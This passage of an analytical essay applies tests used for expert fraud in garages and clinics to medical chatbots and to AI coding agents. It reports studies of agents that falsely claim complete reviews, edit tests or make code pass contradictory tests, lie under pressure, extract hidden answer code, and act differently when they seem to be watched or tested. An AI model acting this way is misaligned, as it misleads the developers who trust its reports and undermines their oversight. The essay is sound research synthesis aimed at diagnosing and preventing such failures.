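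The doctors prescribed few drugs, which limited their chances to overprescribe. They averaged 65 drugs per 100 visits, and 20 of every 100 visits included at least one inappropriate drug. At least 20 of the 65 drugs, or 31 per cent, were inappropriate. The same calculation gives a minimum of 14 per cent for ERNIE Bot. The true shares could be higher, and Si and colleagues report that chatbots and doctors had similar proportions of unneeded tests and drugs. The chatbots therefore seem to overprescribe mainly because they recommend more drugs, rather than because they choose each one less carefully.

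A doctor who prescribes four drugs expects the patient to take them, whereas a chatbot that lists four may be suggesting options to discuss with a doctor. Counting every option as a prescription would exaggerate how much treatment the chatbot recommended.

A typed consultation with a chatbot involves no queue and no patient to examine, so it is more like a vignette than a disguised patient's visit. It would therefore be fairer to compare chatbots with doctors responding to vignettes. The gap in diagnosis might remain, since most clinicians in Meng and colleagues' study failed to diagnose angina even in a vignette.

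### Overtreatment without a fee

ERNIE Bot's free version charged the patients nothing, and nobody bought the drugs it recommended. Because there was no gain from the extra treatment, its recommendations do not meet the definition of fraud used for human experts. The salaried doctors in Madhya Pradesh also overtreated without financial gain, but they may have wanted to please patients or finish early. A chatbot has no reason to finish early, so its overtreatment is stronger evidence that needless tests and drugs alone do not establish fraud.

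Si and colleagues randomly varied the patients' age, sex, wealth, insurance, place of residence and official registration as urban or rural. ERNIE Bot recommended an average of 4.45 drugs to wealthier patients and 3.73 to poorer ones, and it requested slightly more tests for the wealthier patients. The researchers examined many combinations of traits and outcomes, so a few differences could arise by chance, but the difference in drugs is clear enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

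Austrian computer shops charged insured customers more, which was evidence of overcharging. But ERNIE Bot also recommended more treatment for richer patients, though it had nothing to gain from doing so. It may have copied what doctors do for richer patients, or taken wealth as a reason to offer more thorough care. The extra drugs were not clearly unnecessary, since the rise in the share of consultations with an inappropriate drug was not statistically significant. These results make extra treatment weaker evidence of fraud, but they do not provide an innocent explanation for billing for work nobody did.

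Si and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have learned to investigate exhaustively from their training data. A medical textbook lists every test that might be useful, and a model trained on such lists may repeat them for a patient who needs only one or two. The data could also include the habits of doctors who earned money from prescriptions, in which case profit would have influenced the chatbot's recommendations indirectly, even though the chatbot earned nothing. Chinese prescribing habits alone do not explain the overprescribing well, because ChatGPT overprescribed at least as often as ERNIE Bot, which Baidu had trained on a large body of Chinese medical text.

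Caution could produce the same pattern. A chatbot cannot listen to a patient's chest or check on her the next day, and failing to mention a heart problem could be much worse than suggesting an unneeded test. Caution explains unneeded tests better than inappropriate drugs, which can harm the patient. But a chatbot that is unsure of the diagnosis may suggest a drug for each possibility, and ERNIE Bot often had reason to be unsure, since its first diagnosis was wrong in about 45 per cent of consultations. Si and colleagues also point to the lack of accountability, since the chatbot bears none of the cost of the tests and drugs it recommends.

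Uncertainty from asking too few questions cannot fully explain why the chatbots overprescribed. If it were the main cause, chatbots that asked more questions should have overprescribed less. ERNIE Bot's results fit this pattern across the two illnesses. It covered 35 per cent of the essential items for angina and recommended inappropriate drugs in 53 per cent of consultations, while for asthma it covered only 5 per cent and recommended them in 63 per cent. But the other two chatbots covered far more of the essential items than ERNIE Bot and recommended inappropriate drugs at least as often. Telling the chatbots that the patient had a limited budget would help test whether they could leave out the extras, but Si and colleagues have not yet done this.

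Scripted patients may also make chatbots look more useful than they are to real patients, who can forget a symptom or misunderstand the advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* compared human users with language models playing the patient. The simulated patients did better on average, and their results only weakly predicted which cases the human users would get right. Si and colleagues used trained people instead of models, but giving them prepared answers removes some of the same difficulties.

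### Longer jobs and profitable extra work

Neither kind of experiment tested an AI system on a long job that requires tools. A system repairing a computer would have to run tests, interpret the results and check that the repair worked. It could skip a check or falsely claim to have made one. In the market games, sellers received a complete diagnosis for free, so they could not fail by neglecting to look for the problem. The chatbots could neglect to ask questions, but they had no tests to run and never found out whether their treatment worked.

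A study in a simulated emergency department comes closer to such a job. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, adigaskell's blog post about the study, reports that the AI ordered more tests than an expert physician and almost doubled the cost of a session. But in three complex cases, it completed only 22 per cent of the recommended steps in talking to the patient, compared with 62 per cent for human students. The sessions lasted only 20 minutes, however, and the AI had no financial stake in the tests.

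*Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment with real patients at a public hospital in Sichuan. A random group received a link to a chatbot after booking an appointment, on average a day before the visit. The chatbot asked about their symptoms and gave them general medical information, but they still saw a doctor, so the experiment is closer to the studies of better-informed customers than to a test of an AI doctor.

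The experiments also leave out companies that profit when their AI system does unnecessary work. Erlei told Claude that a real person would receive its earnings. At his game's prices of 4 and 8, however, undertreatment and overcharging earned the seller more than honest treatment, but overtreatment did not. A clinic that sold tests through its own chatbot would have an incentive to overtreat, and it would not need to write that incentive into the prompt. It could try several versions of the chatbot and keep the one that brought in the most revenue. That version might overtreat patients even if its instructions told it to serve their interests.

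## Applying the same tests to AI agents' failures

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading and changing files and running commands. It does the kind of long job that the market games and medical chatbots left out. When it finishes, it writes a report, which many developers read instead of checking the code. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined such reports in real work sessions. In one session, a developer's program kept failing because its database tables did not exist. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and reported that they would now exist when the program needed them. The developer restarted the server, got the same errors and complained. The agent then looked at the routine again and found that it discarded every database command because each one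 began with a comment.

This false report has the same three possible causes as the needless starter motor. The agent may have misread the routine and concluded that the repair would work. It may have skipped a test it could have run. Or it may have had evidence that the repair was unproven and claimed success anyway, because its training had rewarded reports of success. The agent found the fault once the developer complained, so it probably had the skill to find it earlier, although the complaint also gave it evidence that the repair had failed.

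Yang and colleagues checked 435 of AI agents' reports from randomly sampled sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37 per cent). They also sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a developer challenged them, and 69 per cent overstated the agent's success. Both counts include honest mistakes.

The definition of fraud for human experts requires knowledge and gain, and people disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Researchers can still run the tests by recording what the agent did, what it wrote in its reasoning (the working text that many models produce before they answer) and what it answers when nothing pushes it towards a particular answer. Here, a knowing misreport means a report that hides or contradicts something the agent wrote in its reasoning or says when asked neutrally.

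The table applies four tests to the database repair and gives the result to expect from each cause.

| Test | The agent misread the routine | It did not check | It knew the repair was unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant the same fault in many programs | Fails even when it has read the routine | Fails mainly when it has not read or run the routine | Claims success although its reasoning notes the doubt |
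| Ask openly whether the routine creates the tables | Says yes | Says no | Says no |
| Reward a working program, not a convincing report | Little change | Checks more often | Admits more failures |
| Tell it that someone will check the result | Little change | Checks more often | Admits more failures |

### A planted fault with a known repair

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) planted defects in sets of files and asked agents to review every file. The five assignments included a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. Each set of files fit in every model's working memory. Across 1,140 runs with twelve models, the researchers recorded what each agent had read. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

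Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (68 per cent). The agent claimed a complete review in 409 of these runs, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. Eleven of the twelve models read every file in some runs, so inability probably does not explain most of the unread files.

The planted defects also make it possible to estimate how many misses occurred because agents had not read the necessary lines. Agents reported a defect 83.2 per cent of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8 per cent of the time when they had not. Altogether they missed defects on 1,702 of 3,420 opportunities. If they had read the necessary lines every time and still missed 16.8 per cent, they would have missed about 575, or about two-thirds fewer, assuming that the unread defects were no harder to recognise than the others.

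Training can teach an agent to stop early, even though agents do not get tired. Smyth and colleagues cite research in which training on short tasks led agents to finish too soon even when they could have continued.

The false claims of a complete review need a separate explanation. An agent that claims to have read a file it never opened resembles a garage that charges for an inspection nobody made. The agent's record shows that the claim is false, but the agent may have lost track of what it had read, or repeated a false claim by a subagent, a second agent to which it had delegated part of the work. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to use subagents, the agents read every file more often. But when a review was still incomplete, they failed to disclose this 83 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. More thorough work did not make the reports more honest, so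 the incomplete reviews and the false claims probably have different causes.

Researchers can also test for overtreatment by asking an agent to repair something that already works. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) fixed software bugs and then gave agents the original bug reports. Agents built on four models changed the already correct code in 60 to 90 per cent of runs, depending on the model. They earned no fee for the extra work, and the bug reports implied that there was still a bug to fix.

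These designs depend on the researchers knowing the right answer. Coding benchmarks usually evaluate repairs with automatic tests, and some of these tests check for details missing from the task description. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites an OpenAI audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least 59.4 per cent of those tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions, so an agent that reports a bug fixed may be right even if its repair fails the tests.

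The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real software problems. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found 55 problems that none of 19 agents solved, although 12 of them needed only a small change to one file. The agents may share a weakness, or some of the tests may be wrong.

### The same case as an open question

In medicine, researchers used vignettes to find out what a clinician knew. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar test to language models, using about 1,500 examples. Each example contains a statement whose truth is known, neutral questions about it, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate the truth, such as a request to write something that would mislead readers. Ren and colleagues asked the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no statements, added two indirect questions. They treated consistent answers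 as the model's belief.

A model is inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth, and it lies if its statement under pressure differs from its belief. A model that states a false belief is therefore inaccurate but honest. The researchers do not count a lie if the model evades the question or has no consistent belief.

Among ten leading models, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. In a wider comparison, models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest. All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so their rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

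Ren and colleagues also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier answer had been honest. Its replies agreed with their classification in 83.6 per cent of cases. This suggests that the model could usually recognise its own falsehoods, but it could have done so by rereading the answer. It does not prove that the model recognised the falsehood while writing it. The researchers built the intent to mislead into the examples instead of measuring it, so some of the lies may be obedience to the prompt, as with the market sellers who were instructed to maximise their own payoff.

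For the database repair, researchers could show the routine to a fresh copy of the agent and ask neutrally whether the routine creates the tables. If the copy says no, the original agent had the skill to see the problem. But, like a vignette, the question also draws attention to the problem, whereas the original agent had a whole program to consider.

If the copy says yes, the agent probably misread the code. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) suggests that this error is common. Agents got 13.5 per cent of their claims about existing code wrong, compared with 5.5 per cent of their claims about what the task required. When they were wrong about code, it most often existed but did something else. The database routine also existed but did not do what the agent claimed.

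### Stated and actual conduct

Researchers can also ask an agent what it would do and then watch what it does. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, first gave seven models dilemmas about shortcuts at work, such as marking a failing test as skipped. They then had the models write 20 small programs. Each task came with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification, so an agent that followed the specification would fail that test. The researchers told the agent to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. They counted it as cheating if the agent changed the test file or made its program pass the contradictory test.

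GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, never chose the shortcut in its 200 dilemmas but cheated in 103 of its 120 coding runs (86 per cent). Two Claude models also never chose the shortcut, and they did not cheat in any coding run. A perfect record in the open questions therefore did not guarantee that a model would code without cheating.

The table gives the results of each model's 120 runs. The last two columns compare runs with and without a note that a human auditor would review every file change. Ozer and Nti added Gemini and Kimi after the planned experiment, so those results are exploratory.

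| Model | Runs with cheating | Cheated and explained the conflict clearly | Recognised the conflict but did not disclose it | Cheating without the auditor note (%) | Cheating with the note (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 | 32 | 97 | 75 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 | 16 | 68 | 70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 | 13 | 67 | 63 |
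| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 | 0 | 95 | 43 |

The agents recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 454 of the 467 runs with cheating, so ignorance does not explain it. But many agents told the user what they had done. Kimi cheated as often as Qwen and disclosed it at least partly every time. In 159 runs, the agent recognised the conflict but omitted it from its report or described it misleadingly. These knowing misreports made up only 19 per cent of all 840 runs, while 56 per cent involved cheating. The 19 per cent figure is less certain because it depends on two language models' classifications of the reasoning and reports, whereas the 56 per cent figure comes from the code itself.

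Even the cheating may partly reflect unclear instructions. Ozer and Nti repeated the experiment but told the agent that the specification took priority and that it should leave the contradictory test failing and report the conflict. No model cheated in 280 runs, so all of them could do the job honestly. But the added instruction also said that reporting a conflict was acceptable, so it changed what the agent could expect to be rewarded for as well as making the rule clearer.

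An investigator can look for such a conflict before blaming the agent. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a system that translates the task and its tests into a formal language, in which a computer can prove that no program could satisfy both. The system missed 8.1 per cent of conflicts, while a language model asked to judge missed 39.8 per cent. Conflicting instructions make it harder to call the agent's work dishonest, though they do not excuse a misleading report. *SpecGuard* also says that Arx and colleagues saw leading coding agents modify the checks on their work in 2025.

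### A change in the reward

A more direct test changes what the agent believes will earn it a reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) do this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by training models further on artificial documents. They warn that a change in behaviour can be ambiguous. A model that starts using a certain style of code after learning that the grader prefers it may be seeking the reward, or may have inferred that the user likes the style too.

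In the database case, researchers could train one copy of the agent to believe that the grader runs the program, and another to believe that the grader only reads the report. Both copies would know that the user wants a working program. If the second copy falsely claims success more often, its belief about the reward contributed to the false claims. As in the computer-shop experiments, comparing the two cancels out the errors they share. But a copy that expects the grader to run the program also has a reason to test it more carefully. The difference in false claims would include the effects of low effort as well as knowing misreports, so the researchers would have to check whether each copy had run the program before making its claim.

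Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about what it had done, which OpenAI blamed on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still described 48 per cent of their incomplete reviews as complete. The new training may have reduced the problem without solving it, or it may not have carried over to file reviews.

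A garage is paid at the time of the repair, but an AI agent's rewards usually came earlier, during training. Removing the reward from the current job may therefore not change the agent's behaviour, even if past rewards caused it.

It is also possible that training never rewarded a false claim. Smyth and colleagues point out that if the training tasks were easy, agents may always have done the work they reported. Training would then never have taught them the difference between finishing a job and saying they had finished it, and that difference would appear only when they were given longer jobs.

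### A change in whether someone seems to be watching

Ozer and Nti's auditor note reduced GPT-5.6's cheating from 97 to 75 per cent and Kimi's from 95 to 43 per cent, but it had little or no effect on the other models that cheated. Across the five models in the planned experiment, the overall reduction was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The results with the extra instruction about priorities show that an observation test can greatly underestimate an agent's ability to avoid cheating. The reasoning applied to the Tanzanian clinicians implies that GPT-5.6 could have avoided at least 22 of every 97 cases of cheating, and it gives a lower bound of zero for Qwen. But both models stopped cheating completely when the instructions were clear, so they could have avoided all of it. An agent may therefore be able to avoid cheating even if it does not respond to an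 observer. DeepSeek's reasoning mentioned the chance of detection in 18 per cent of its cheating runs without the note and 53 per cent with it, yet it cheated almost as often with the note as without it.

An agent may also behave well in every version of the experiment because it recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the classifier would correctly identify the test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time in each model, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

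But a model that can tell tests from real work does not necessarily behave differently in them. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a gap in compliance of more than 1 per cent. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same when they mentioned being tested as when they did not. Test recognition is therefore a reason to be cautious about good results, but not to dismiss them. It is an even weaker reason to discount bad results, since an agent that misreports its work in a recognisable test has still misreported it.

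### Repeating the same case

Researchers can run an agent many times on exactly the same job, with no memory of earlier attempts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this to split errors into a consistent part, called bias, and an inconsistent part, called variance:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

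Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on science, coding and safety questions, usually running each question at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that were inconsistent. They conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

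Inconsistency is not the same as innocence, however. For coding tasks, the researchers recorded whether each automatic test passed. If a test passes with probability $p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$, the variance is $p(1-p)$ and the total error is $1-p$. The incoherence is therefore

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p.$$

For a single test, incoherence equals the success rate, so it doesn't show why an agent failed. On a test of honesty, an agent that knowingly misreports its work in three of every ten runs has an incoherence of 0.7, so most of its error looks random. The same is true of a garage that cheats three customers in ten.

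An agent can also fail consistently without being dishonest. Mehta gave four models 50 software problems and ran each model five times on every problem. On 19 of the problems, GPT-5 submitted a repair in all five runs, and all five repairs failed. The failed repairs for the same problem were far more alike than repairs for unrelated problems. Mehta concludes that the agent misread the problem in the same way each time. But the problems came from SWE-bench Verified, so some of these repeated failures could also be due to tests that reject correct solutions.

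Hägele and colleagues also limit their conclusion to tasks like theirs, where they think training did not reward the wrong thing. They worry that if training did reward the wrong thing, consistent errors would come to dominate as models become more capable. Their results are therefore weak evidence about agents whose graders reward convincing reports.

### A measurement that depends on the cause

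METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had to decide how to count cheating when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

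METR's standard method counts runs with cheating as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40). Discarding those runs raises the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes raises it to more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

The estimates differ because a run in which the model cheats does not show whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure treats the model as incapable, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding such runs avoids both mistakes, but it left METR without data for several informative long tasks. Rerunning those tasks with the loopholes closed and clearer instructions would help show whether the model can do them honestly, since a change in wording ended the cheating in Ozer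 and Nti's small programs.

OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

### What carries over from garages and clinics

Researchers can give an AI agent the same job repeatedly and change only one sentence, which makes some comparisons much cleaner than in a garage. If the agent succeeds in some runs and fails in others, complete inability is a poor explanation for the failures, although a few successes may be luck.

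But a thousand runs of one model are not like visits to a thousand garages, because the copies share the same knowledge and habits. If $n$ runs are divided equally among models, with $m$ runs each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same model, they provide about as much information about models in general as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. Smyth and colleagues' 1,140 runs average 95 per model. With an assumed correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about 110 independent runs.

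Different models can also share errors. In Mehta's experiment, all four models failed the same eight of the 50 problems in every run. A second model may therefore repeat a mistake that a second mechanic would have caught.

The proportions found among people cannot be used as base rates for AI agents. Village doctors and coding agents differ in what they know, how they learned it and what they gain, so the share of doctors' failures caused by ignorance is not evidence of why an agent misreports a repair.

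Even among AI experiments, the proportions depend on the chosen task. Smyth and colleagues made their assignments demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. In Ozer and Nti's tasks, an agent could not pass every test without breaking the specification. Yang and colleagues' figure of 37 per cent comes from real sessions, so it is a better guide to how often reports are wrong, but it does not separate the wrong reports by cause.

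### Remedies and the cost of choosing the wrong one

An agent that misreads code needs better information, a more capable model or a checker with different weaknesses. Asking it to think first may not help. Mehta had GPT-5 explain its understanding of the bug before changing anything, and the share of successful repairs rose only from 44.4 to 46.0 per cent. Combining several attempts helps if the errors vary between attempts. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts but left the consistent error unchanged.

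If the agent did not look, the developer can require evidence that it has looked, such as the output of the repaired program or a list of the files it opened. Requiring the agent to use subagents also made reviews more complete. If the agent knowingly misreported, the developer needs to change what training rewards, set clear rules about conflicting instructions, and add checks that the agent cannot see or alter.

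Treating an honest misreading as deception can lead a developer to restrict or abandon a useful agent, while its next version keeps misreading the same code. It can also make real deception harder to find, because training that punishes every suspicious report could encourage models to evade detection. METR warns that if future models show much less misconduct, they may have learned to do this.

The opposite mistake is to treat a knowing misreport as a lack of skill. A developer who responds with more training under the same grader may get more convincing reports instead of better work. Smyth and colleagues cite research in which training on human feedback improved models' ability to persuade evaluators more than it improved their correctness. Users who trust such reports also miss real faults. In their own experiment, Smyth and colleagues found that agents that falsely claimed a complete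 review missed 58 per cent of the planted defects, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had read something from every file.

A developer can reduce both risks by comparing the agent's report with the record of its work, which catches a false claim whatever its cause. Yang and colleagues built an automatic checker that does this. On a scale where 100 is perfect, it scored 93 at telling faithful reports from unfaithful ones, about 13 points more than a model simply asked to find false claims. They also found that when a user noticed and challenged a false report, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent time.
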